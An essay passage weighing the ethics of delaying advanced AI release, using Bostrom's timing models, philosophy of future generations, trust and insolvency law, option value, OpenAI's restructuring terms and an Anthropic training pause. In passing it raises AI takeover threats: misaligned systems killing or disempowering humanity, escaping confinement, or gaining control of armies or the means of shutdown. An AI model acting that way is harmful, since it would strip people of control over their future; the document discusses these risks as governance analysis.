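A trustee can break the duty before any grandchild exists. If he bets the whole fund on a horse, he is in breach immediately, and a guardian for the unborn can go to court without waiting for a birth. Later births affect who receives the compensation, not whether he did wrong. But a family trust always has someone next in line, and extinction leaves no one. Anyone who thinks the steward did something terrible to the future therefore has to say who was harmed, or explain why it was terrible even though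 no one was.

### Different people in every future

On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. The philosopher Derek Parfit summed up this idea as the claim that what is bad must be bad for someone. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who may or may not come to exist also count, so a future without them can be worse even if it is worse for nobody.

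Parfit also showed how little of the future this idea covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a conflict between intuitions. An act seems wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody, and giving a person a flawed life that is worth living doesn't make things worse for them if they could not otherwise have existed. Yet some acts of this kind seem wrong, such as when a woman with a temporary illness conceives a child who will have a painful condition, although she could wait two months and have a different, healthy child.

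The date of an AI release has the same effect on a much larger scale. It would change which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they conceive, so within a century or so almost no one alive would have existed if the steward had chosen a different date. If early release left them a worse world, they could not say that waiting would have been better for them, because other people would have been born instead. A person-affecting view therefore excludes nearly all later generations even when humanity survives.

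Trust law avoids this problem by describing beneficiaries by their place in the family. William Nestle left his money to his grandchildren, whoever they turned out to be, and no court would have asked whether Georgina would still have been born if the bank had bought different shares. A steward could likewise owe something to the people of 2126, whoever they are. This is a good answer if people are alive in 2126, but if humanity is extinct by then, no one will fit the description.

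### Why else might extinction be bad?

Extinction would kill everyone alive, and every view discussed here counts that as a disaster. But Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. The difference is that others will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

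Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks the people who would never exist give us no reason against causing extinction. As a contractualist, she thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people who never exist can't reject anything. So the only reasons she accepts against causing extinction are the pain, early deaths and psychological harm that existing people would suffer. It seems to follow that a generation would do nothing wrong by freely deciding to have no children, if nobody suffered.

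Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, answer Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who both hold that preventing happy lives is not what makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that merely possible people may have claims to exist. If so, the people whom extinction prevents from existing would have a complaint against it, but so would too many others. A couple who decide against a third child would also be denying someone's claim, and few people think the couple need to justify their decision.

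Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, thinks that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to something of final value is to sustain it. Similarly, people can regret the death of a language without thinking that its unborn speakers have lost anything. Like Jonas's duty, the duty to sustain humanity is owed to no individual. But it doesn't obviously grow with the number of future lives, so it gives the steward no reason to think that V is a million times G.

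Frick also discusses an objection by the philosopher John Broome to the idea that adding happy people is neutral, neither good nor bad. Suppose a woman's life scores 60 without a child. She could have a child who scores 50 and stay at 60 herself, which by hypothesis is no worse than having no child. Or she could accept a hard pregnancy that lowers her own score to 59 and raises the same child's to 80. That is surely better than 60 and 50, so it can't be worse than having no child either. Yet it leaves the woman worse off than if she had no child, and adding the child is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out harms to existing people. A steward who is neutral about future people therefore can't assume that an option is worse overall whenever it harms the living.

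Samuel Scheffler (2024) suggests that human extinction would be bad partly because of how it would affect the lives of people who already exist. In his lectures, he uses "the afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after we die. He borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile but nobody dies early. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) summarises his conjecture that people would stop valuing many of their activities, perhaps even food, art and sex. If so, we are less egoistic than we think, because we value what we do as part of something that will outlast us.

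Scheffler's argument gives even a steward who counts only the living a reason to care whether anyone comes next, though it is hard to say how strong a reason. A sudden catastrophe would leave nobody alive to become discouraged, but it would still defeat the hopes of everyone who was working for their children or for science. People also still write novels even though they know that the Earth will one day become uninhabitable. They seem to need successors for a good while, but having them for a billion years may add little.

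### Forty years against fourteen hundred

Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case for speed on behalf of the living, though he argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk should take priority over avoiding delay. His paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is about AI far more capable than any human being. He adopts a person-affecting view that counts only existing people, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

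Bostrom thinks a patient with severe heart disease is a better comparison for humanity's situation than Russian roulette, which critics of the AI race often use. Without an operation, the patient will probably die within months, though her risk on any given day is small. Surgery might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years. Bostrom argues that humanity is in her position because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

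His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of just over 30. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

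(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the long lifespan, just as the results of Jones's models came from halved mortality. If AI added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The 97% limit is also based only on life expectancy, and a gamble can raise life expectancy even if hardly anyone would take it.

### Deaths during delay

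A patient can also postpone surgery until she finds a better surgeon, and a steward can postpone a launch while researchers make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. To model this, Bostrom assumes everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year until the launch.

In the running example, launching now carries a 2% risk, so people can expect 0.98 × 1,400 = 1,372 more years. If the steward waits five years to halve the risk, about 12% of people die first. The average person lives 4.7 years during the wait, and has an 88.25% chance of reaching a launch that 99% of the time brings another 1,400 years:

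4.7 + 0.8825 × 0.99 × 1,400 ≈ 1,228.

Waiting shortens the average person's expected life by 144 years. Even if the five years of work removed the risk completely, waiting would be better only if launching now carried a risk above about 11%.

The 12% is too high because real populations include many children and young adults. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people die in five years, or 4% of those now alive. With 4%, waiting gives about 1,337 years. Launching now is still better, but by 35 years instead of 144.

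More generally, the steward should keep waiting until another year of safety work would be expected to save fewer people than would die of ordinary causes during that year. The table uses Bostrom's formula for a system that starts with a 50% risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
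| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Very slow progress in research favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves so little, and very fast progress favours an early one because the research is soon done. Delays should be longest when progress is moderate. If the starting risk were extremely high and research made no progress, the steward should never launch.

In the running example, the risk halves every five years, and under the formula the steward should launch once it has fallen to about 15%. At that point, waiting another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of the people who would otherwise have benefited would die in that time. At the real yearly death rate of about 0.8%, the launch point drops to around 5%. A simplifying assumption about how people die therefore triples the extinction risk that the steward should accept.

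### Impatience and better lives

People may care less about years far in the future, so Bostrom discounts later years by 3% a year in some of his models. A lifespan of 1,400 years is then equivalent to about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 years to about 18. This lowers the highest risk worth taking in the choice between now and never from 97% to 44%.

Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. The next table again uses the one-in-40 death rate, and shows the risk at which the steward should launch if safety work halves the risk every five years.

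| Life after the launch | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Twice as good | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Immeasurably better | 15.3% | 28.4% |

If life after the launch would be only as good as it is now, impatience makes the steward more cautious, because the distant centuries that the gamble might win count for less. But if life would be much better, an impatient steward accepts a higher risk at launch to avoid delaying the improvement. However good the new life might be, the risk worth taking has a limit, because people can enjoy that life only if they survive the launch.

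Most people are also cautious with their own lives, and few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. Bostrom allows for this by giving less weight to each extra year when someone already expects many. With values he takes from health economics, this lengthens the best delays but doesn't change the general pattern.

### The old, the sick and the young

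An average can hide a conflict between the people it covers. In the running example, an 80-year-old with, say, a 30% chance of dying within five years can expect 1,372 more years if the steward launches now, but only about 974 if the steward waits five years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in that time is 0.35%, can expect 1,372 more years if the steward launches now and 1,386 if the steward waits. On these figures, anyone whose chance of dying within five years is below about 1.4% does better if the steward waits. That includes most people under forty in rich countries.

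Bostrom sees the conflict and thinks priority for the worse off would favour an earlier launch. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose, and some of them can't wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it is no great gain. On that view, the young have the stronger claim, and the steward should wait much longer. Bostrom thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those patients wanted to go on living, though the study doesn't show how much anyone would value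 living for many centuries.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Safety research may progress faster once a superintelligent system exists. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps another year, then diminishing returns. A pause therefore achieves most after developers have built the system and before they release it widely. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is better to develop the system faster to reach this period sooner.

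He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause should also depend on test results. In one version of the model, the steward doesn't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and learns more from a series of tests, which dangerous systems usually fail. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they can identify a very dangerous system. They help only if the steward is willing to delay when a system fails them.

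He thinks pauses can go wrong, because work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He worries least about a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. But the advice to hurry first and pause later could also fail. If several companies reach the point where they are meant to pause at the same time, none may feel able to stop, and the steward will have given up the slower years of safety work for a pause that never happens.

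### The impersonal verdict

An impersonal view reverses the result of the running example and favors waiting. The reasoning of "Astronomical Waste" implies that reducing risk by one percentage point matters far more than avoiding a five-year delay. This can hold even if the future isn't astronomically large. On Bostrom's death rate, each living person loses 144 years of life by waiting, and the delay protects 1% of the future. If the steward counts everyone's years equally, waiting is better as long as a population of eight billion people not yet born would otherwise last more than 14,400 years. With the real death rate, 3,500 years would be enough. At that rate, a steward who gave each year of an unborn person's life only a hundredth of the weight would need a future of 350,000 years, slightly longer than our species has existed.

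*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this verdict on impersonal grounds. An asteroid that killed everyone might end civilisation on Earth, but an AI that killed everyone could build a civilisation of its own. An impartial utilitarian would have to count its members if they were conscious and lived well. The essay argues that this leaves the harm to people now alive, who have good reason to prefer speed if they think the risk of extinction is below about 15%.

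Readers of the essay replied that nobody knows whether AI systems would have lives of value or care about anything people care about. The essay answers that nobody knows that they wouldn't, either. But a steward doesn't need to be certain that the successors' lives would be worthless. If there is a 50% chance that they would be, the AI catastrophe still loses half the future in expectation, and the threshold of 14,400 years only doubles. The essay's argument also doesn't work for a steward who thinks, like Frick, that humanity is worth sustaining for its own sake.

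### What living people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He regards the restriction to existing people as a deniability clause that would let Bostrom disown policies the paper encourages. He also objects that the models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore their preferences. He suspects that most people would not accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that the paper never mentions consent.

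The surgery comparison makes this last complaint especially hard to answer, because a surgeon who operated without asking, having calculated that the operation was worth the risk, would lose her licence. In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that one can analyse a patient's options without deciding for the patient, and that the same is true of AI. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a steward who acts on the result without asking anyone.

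Other readers pointed out that besides long lives, living people want their children to do well and the world not to end. The paper does consider love for other people, and argues that its effects may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young might accept some risk for the sake of the old. Bostrom conceded that a wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis, which he had put off.

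Evidence on the strength of that wish is mixed. Governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, but they also leave large debts to their successors. In a 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, most people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity until the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences. A steward who relied on people's first answers might be acting on a view they would give up after considering those consequences.

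Readers also questioned who would get the extra years. If the treatment reached only one person in ten, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and a launch would raise the average at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. A launch could also lead to outcomes worse than death. A small group might use the system to dominate everyone else, or the system might keep people alive in misery. Bostrom notes that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, and concludes that an even higher chance of misalignment could be tolerable. But a steward who regards permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe may count the survivors' lives as a further harm.

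One commenter objected that the life-expectancy calculation treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97% of people for certain to give the rest very long lives. Jones's models face the same objection. Bostrom answered that the simple model was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that organising a massacre may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they also count against settling the question by life expectancy.

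Another reader observed that every earlier generation could have made the same argument. If medieval rulers had believed that some experiment offered a small chance of immortality and a large chance of ending the world, the same calculation would have favored trying it, and we would probably not be here.

Bostrom doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it might be one part of a more complicated ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories share the decision, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies on its own. Philosophers often do this, and he did it for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

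### May a steward take this view?

A trustee of a family trust who counted only people now alive would be in breach, because he would be treating the widow as his only beneficiary just because the grandchildren had not been born. The duty of impartiality allows him to favour her, perhaps heavily, but not to ignore the grandchildren. So a steward with duties to both present and future people can't adopt a view on which future people count for nothing.

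A defender of the person-affecting view would reply that calling future people remainder beneficiaries assumes what is in dispute. Settlors create remainder beneficiaries by naming them in a deed, and no deed names the people of 2300. If nobody can lose by never existing, the steward has no duty to bring them into existence, just as a trustee has no duty to see that grandchildren are born. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the steward is a trustee for both present and future beneficiaries.

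Counting only people now alive also has consequences that few people would accept. It implies that burying a poison that will leak in 200 years does no harm. Adding people who will exist whatever we choose hardly helps, because so few of those alive in 200 years will meet that condition. The group that counts also changes over time. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a steward who waits five years will then have to count some 650 million people whose interests previously counted for nothing, whereas trust law includes such people from the start.

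The person-affecting sum is still useful for showing what one class of beneficiaries would lose. In a five-year delay, something like 310 million people would lose their chance of the benefits, and most of this loss would fall on the old and the sick. A trustee who favours growth may owe the widow something from capital, as the trustee in *Kline* did. The steward could similarly release narrower medical systems during the delay, if they are safe enough. Bostrom observes that a breakthrough against ageing, from weaker AI or from ordinary research, would make much longer waits worthwhile for the living. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could expect no more deaths during fifty years of safety work than they would now expect during a wait of less than ten years.

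## Which rules do law and practice place between balancing and absolute priority?

Over three centuries, English judges have written rules for people who manage property that others will inherit, and economists and state attorneys general have since added more. Some of these rules would considerably restrain the steward of a dangerous AI system, though others would do so much less than they first seem to.

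### Living in the castle without pulling it down

In 1714 Gilbert Vane told his parents, Lord and Lady Barnard, that he wanted to marry the daughter of a rich commoner. According to Raby Castle's *The tale of the old hell cat of Raby* (2021), they were so angry that they set about destroying his inheritance. His father paid his estate manager £50 to hire 200 workmen, who stripped the castle of its lead and glass doors within days.

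Quimbee's *Vane v. Lord Barnard* explains that Lord Barnard had already transferred the castle to his son and later heirs but kept a life tenancy for himself. A life tenant is the equivalent, for land, of an income beneficiary, and the law of waste forbids him to do lasting damage to the property. But the deed provided that nobody could sue Lord Barnard at law for waste, so he may have thought he could do as he liked.

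Gilbert went to the Court of Chancery, which could restrain conduct that the ordinary courts had to allow. *Lord Bernard’s Case*, a digest of the 1716 ruling, records that the Lord Chancellor ordered Gilbert's father to stop and to restore the house to the condition in which he had received it. The Lord Chancellor thought the clause in the deed excused a life tenant only for letting a building decay. Later judges read such clauses more generously and let life tenants fell ordinary timber or open new mines, but still did not let them wreck the house. *Use By The General Owner In Possession Part 5* quotes a judge who applied the same limit to an outright owner whose land might later pass to someone else, saying that such an owner could not "blow up the mansion with gunpowder" out of spite.

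This rule sets a prohibition within a balancing scheme. Lord Barnard could live in the castle and take the rents for the rest of his life without anyone weighing his comfort against his son's, but he could not destroy the house, whatever price the lead would fetch. A steward under a similar rule would weigh harms against benefits in most decisions, but a short list of acts would be forbidden regardless of their benefits.

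The law of waste deals with destroying property, though, and gives much less guidance on risking it. Lord Barnard was allowed to light a fire in every grate, even though each fire had some chance of burning the castle down. Releasing an AI with a 2% chance of catastrophe is more like lighting one of those fires than like sending in 200 workmen to strip the castle.

The rule works better for disempowerment because it can define waste by particular acts rather than by a percentage of the future's value. People could lose control of their future through acts that anyone can recognise beforehand, such as giving an AI system permanent command of an army or removing the last means of switching it off. A steward could treat those acts as waste while still weighing the benefits of using AI in hospitals and tax offices. The rule doesn't solve the problem of gradual loss of control.

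Since 1925 an English statute has let a settlor give a life tenant even the right to wreck the house, if the document grants it expressly. A steward has no settlor to give that permission. Gilbert also had the advantage of seeing the workmen arrive, and his father could put the lead back. A court that wanted to protect people from an AI system would have to act before the damage began.

### Lending on a brickfield

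Judging Lord Barnard's fires requires a rule about how much risk is too much. In January 1878 two trustees, Jonathan Learoyd and William Carter, lent £3,500 on a mortgage of ten acres of land with a brickworks on it. Of this, £3,000 came from a trust that paid its income to a woman for life, after which the capital would go to her children. The brickmaking business failed, and the trust lost its money.

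In *Learoyd v Whiteley* (1887), the House of Lords held trustees liable although nobody doubted that they were honest and had wanted the highest interest they could get for the trust. Lord Watson observed that prudent businessmen often make speculative investments with their own money, but that a trustee must keep to the kinds of investment the trust permits and avoid any of them that are "attended with hazard".

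Lord Watson also said that a trustee should normally lend no more than two-thirds of the value of farmland and no more than half the value of trade premises, though he called these margins a guide for careful investors and not a fixed limit. A loan of £3,500 therefore needed a brickworks worth £7,000. The valuer had put this one at £7,200 as a going concern, of which the land accounted for only £2,000, but thought it would fetch 10% less if the business closed. That would be £6,480, which is £520 too little, and Lord Watson thought even this estimate took no account of a slump in the brick trade.

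Unlike a limit on probability, a margin like this did not require the trustees to know the chance that the brick trade would collapse. They only needed to know what the security would be worth if it did. Similarly, a steward who can't tell whether the risk from an AI system is 0.4% or 25% could ask whether people could still contain the system if training had failed to give it the aims its developers wanted. The steward has a margin if they could, but not if safety depends entirely on the training having worked.

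In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), Brightman J drew the same line between a prudent degree of risk and a hazard. The bank was trustee of 99.8% of the shares in a family property company. Advisers thought the company would be easier to sell to the public if it developed property as well as managing it. The bank agreed, provided the beneficiaries' income didn't suffer, and then left the project to the directors. The directors bought into a site at the Old Bailey in London for more than it was worth as an investment, failed to get planning permission, and lost heavily.

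Brightman J accepted that prudent people take risks, but he called this project a gamble because it needed several doubtful things to go right. The company had to get planning permission, persuade numerous owners to sell or join in, raise the money on acceptable terms and make enough progress before the trust ended. If each step had a 70% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of all four succeeding would be only 24%. A plan for releasing AI that needs every test to be accurate and every safeguard to hold is suspect for the same reason.

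The company had a wealthy partner that was happy to take the risk, but Brightman J thought this had little relevance to what a trustee could do. Similarly, the founders of an AI company may be willing to accept a 2% chance of catastrophe for themselves, but that doesn't make it a prudent risk for everyone else.

This rule resembles a risk threshold and shares some of its weaknesses, since somebody still has to decide where prudence ends. But the judges looked at what the trustee could lose, how good the evidence was and whose property it was, instead of fixing a percentage. Modern trustees have more freedom than Lord Watson allowed, because they can spread their risks. The Victorian rule fits a steward better, because a steward can't.

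Both decisions also depended on how little the trustees had found out. Learoyd and Carter had relied on their valuers' opinion that the brickworks was good security, and had otherwise asked only whether the borrowers were respectable. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Halsbury, said that a trustee may rely on an expert for a valuation, but must judge for himself whether a speculative loan is acceptable. Brightman J found that the bank should have kept itself informed, and that a professional trustee owes a higher standard of care than an amateur. A steward could therefore rely on an outside evaluator to measure what a system can do, but would have to judge for itself whether the danger was acceptable, and could rely even less on the developer's good reputation.

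The judges disagreed about whether future beneficiaries affect the standard of care. In the Court of Appeal, Lindley LJ had said that a trustee should take as much care as a prudent person would when investing for people he felt morally bound to provide for, including those who would benefit only later. Lord Halsbury rejected the idea that the standard depends on whether anyone is waiting to inherit. Lord FitzGerald was unwilling to disregard the children entirely. On Lord Halsbury's view, a steward who gave the unborn no weight would still have to avoid hazards for the sake of the living.

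### A weight that grows as ruin approaches

Company directors face a related problem when a business gets into trouble. Suppose a company has £100 million in assets and owes £100 million. Its directors can take a gamble that will leave it with either £160 million or £20 million, with equal chances. The gamble loses £10 million on average, but directors who thought only of the shareholders would take it, because the shareholders would get £60 million if it succeeded and lose nothing if it failed. The creditors would be repaid in full if it succeeded but would get only £20 million if it failed.

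English law deals with this by giving creditors more weight as the company's position gets worse. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022). In May 2009 the directors of AWA paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was solvent, but it might one day have to pay an unknown amount to clean up pollution. Almost ten years later it went into insolvent administration, and the company that had taken over its legal claims tried to recover the dividend from the directors.

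The claim failed because a real risk of future insolvency was not enough to bring the creditors' interests into the decision. The judges described three stages.

| State of the company | How directors must treat creditors' interests |
|---|---|
| Solvent, with a real risk of insolvency later | No separate weight |
| Insolvent or close to it, or insolvent liquidation probable | Weigh them against shareholders' interests, more heavily as the trouble deepens |
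| Insolvent liquidation or administration inevitable | Treat them as paramount |

Lord Briggs explained why creditors don't come first as soon as a company is insolvent. If they did, directors would tend to shut the business immediately to protect themselves, although many insolvent companies recover. Start-ups, for example, often owe more than they own until they have something to sell.

The Court of Appeal relied on this reasoning in *Next Generation Holdings Limited & Anor v Alec Finch & Anor* (2026), where two directors of an insurance broker had taken £3.51 million of clients' money to pay its bills. The directors were liable for the missing money, but not for the losses the business made while it kept trading. The law imposes no general duty to stop trading when a company is making losses, or even when it is insolvent. Giving safety absolute priority could similarly push a steward to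 halt everything at the first sign of danger.

In *Sequana*, Lady Arden took a stricter view than her colleagues. As Phillips, Arnold and Kok explain in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA*, she thought that directors of a company in distress must not materially harm its creditors, and may attempt a rescue only if satisfied that it would leave creditors as a body better off than immediate liquidation. Applied to AI, her test would allow the release of a system only if the people exposed to the risk, including future generations, could expect to be better off than without it. A system with a 2% chance of causing catastrophe might pass if it removed other dangers that added up to more than 2%, but would fail if it only made people now alive richer.

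The majority's rule applies too late for AI. Under it, a steward facing a 2% risk would still be in the top row of the table, as AWA's directors were. Even a 25% chance of disaster is well short of probable. Courts can wait because companies usually decline in stages and leave something for their creditors, whereas an AI catastrophe might come without warning and leave nothing. A steward who borrowed the sliding scale would have to start it at a far lower risk.

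The scale also fails to fit extinction at its far end, where liquidation is inevitable and creditors' interests become paramount because creditors will receive whatever is left. If extinction were inevitable, future generations would have no interests left to protect, and the steward could only try to make the remaining time better for the living. The steward should therefore give future people the most weight while extinction can still be prevented. Inevitable disempowerment is closer to insolvency, because people would survive it and the terms on which they lost control would matter to everyone born later.

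A sliding scale can still change the steward's decision. Suppose the value of the future (V) is 50 times the value of having the benefits five years early (G). By waiting, the steward gains 0.51G in extra safety and gives up 0.99G in benefits, so under ordinary balancing the steward should release. If the steward counts the extra safety double once the risk reaches 2%, the gain becomes 1.02G and the steward should wait. If the weight rises smoothly with the risk, a slightly higher risk estimate raises it only slightly, so safety does not suddenly outrank everything else.

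The steward would need a reason to double the weight, though. In *Sequana*, creditors' interests gain weight as insolvency approaches because more of the money the directors are risking belongs, in effect, to the creditors. The expected-value sum already accounts for how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would destroy, so adding weight as the risk rises counts the same danger twice unless something else justifies it, such as evidence that stewards tend to underestimate large risks.

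The worry about one-sided gambles applies to AI companies, because their investors can make enormous gains but can lose only what they put in, apart from what they would lose along with everyone else. *Sequana* also confirmed that shareholders cannot approve a breach of the duty to consider creditors. On the same principle, an AI company could not defend a reckless release by showing that its investors or customers had agreed to it.

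### Leaving investors out of the decision

Another approach is to forbid directors to consider investors' interests on certain issues. The California Attorney General (2025) included such a rule in an agreement with OpenAI, which was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit retains control of the new company. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

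The clause gives the mission priority over money, which looks a lot like putting safety first, but safety is only part of the mission. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, secured the same commitment and said in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". The department describes the mission more broadly, as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity, including through its safe development and distribution.

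A director deciding whether to release a system must therefore ignore the share price but may still count the patients the system could save. Suppose V is 100 times G. Releasing now, at a 2% risk, is worth 98.98G, and waiting five years to halve the risk to 1% is worth 99G, so the director should wait, though the margin is small. If the director could also count extra profits from an early release worth a twentieth of G, releasing now would be worth about 99.03G and the director would release, but the clause forbids counting those profits.

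If V is only 50 times G, the benefits to humanity justify releasing now even without counting profit, so the clause makes no difference. The clause removes a conflict of interest, as a trustee's duty of loyalty does, but doesn't change how present people are weighed against future people. A director could read "safe" in the mission as a condition that comes before everything else, but nothing in the agreement requires that reading.

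The agreement also lets a committee of the nonprofit stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even when the risk is below the company's own thresholds. The committee can therefore block a model that an ordinary risk threshold would allow, even if the model offers large benefits. This power is useful if the risk estimate might be wrong, but the committee has no duty to use it at any particular level of risk.

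Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a group critical of the change, describes the outcome as a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan but also points to gaps. The clause doesn't expressly cover other decisions in which money and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. When the restructuring took effect, the same people sat on both boards, with one exception. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could make its directors favour speed. Removing investors from the decision achieves less if the people making it would also gain from a fast release.

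Directors may consider profits when a decision is ordinary business, so much depends on what counts as a safety issue. One director could see bringing a launch forward by six months as ordinary business, while another could see it as a safety question.

On the other hand, an outsider can enforce this rule. The Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the department says OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The attorney general is the nearest thing an AI company has to the guardian the court appointed for the great-grandchildren in *Gilmore*. Nobody has yet tested whether "all of humanity" includes people who have not been born.

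### Waiting to find out

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why a decision-maker should be slower to take an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of wild land. The owner can leave the land alone this year and still build on it next year, but can't restore what was there after building. If useful information may arrive in the meantime, leaving the land alone has an extra value, which economists call option value, even if the owner doesn't dislike risk.

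Suppose the next five years are worth 10 points without a new AI system, and everything after them is worth 90. The system would make both periods a fifth better, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a hidden flaw that would end everything as soon as it was released. Never releasing it is worth 100 points and releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 120 = 108, so a steward who compares only these two options should release it now.

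The steward can also keep the system back for five years and test it. If the tests would reveal any flaw, the steward would release a sound system and discard a flawed one. The first five years are then worth 10, and the later period is worth 108 with a sound system and 90 without one:

10 + 0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 90 = 116.2.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never release | 100 |
| Release now | 108 |
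| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 107.2 |
| Wait, with tests that catch half of all flawed systems | 111.7 |
| Wait, with tests that catch every flawed system | 116.2 |

Waiting without learning anything is slightly worse than releasing now, because people go without the benefits for five years and then take the same gamble. Perfect tests would add 9 points, a one-in-ten chance of saving a future worth 90. In this example, the tests only need to catch about one flawed system in eleven for the wait to be worthwhile.

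Researchers could also use the delay to make the system safer. If they could not detect flaws but could lower the chance of one from 10% to 9%, waiting would be worth 108.3, slightly more than releasing now. A delay has no such value if they learn and improve nothing, and tests have no value if the steward would release the system whatever the results.

Arrow and Fisher's landowner loses a year's profit by waiting, but patients who die during the five-year wait never get the medicine, so some of the harm from delay is irreversible too. The example includes that harm in the 2 points of benefit that people miss in the first period. A steward who thought this figure too low would need better tests to justify waiting. The steward also has to keep control of the decision, because the option is lost if a rival releases a similar system in the third year.

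If Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest once the system exists, the steward may learn more by building it and keeping it confined than by stopping before training begins. But building it would have to be reversible, and it might not be if the system could escape or someone could steal it.

### Six weeks at Anthropic and a ban in Congress

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research is continuing.

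The delay resembles the rule about keeping options open. Anthropic can start training in January almost as easily as in November, so it gives up little by waiting, and the wait is worthwhile if the security and alignment work succeeds. But Amodei gave a date for the earliest restart, and a strict version of the rule would also name the results Anthropic needs before it begins.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause depends on a result, so it is closer to Lord Watson's refusal to approve a loan without an adequate margin. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. That pause comes after the model exists, which is the stage Bostrom favours.

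In December the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Its median estimate was that six weeks of delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. By that estimate, the delay gives the world almost no extra time. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be, which was Amodei's stated reason for waiting.

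If the estimate is right, the living probably lose very little. Suppose the delay also postpones AI's medical benefits by two and a half days, and those benefits would prevent one death in a hundred. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 4,250 more people would die. In a world of eight billion, lowering the chance of extinction by about one in two million would save as many people in expectation. If the six weeks of work lower it by at least that much, a steward could accept the trade without valuing future generations at all.

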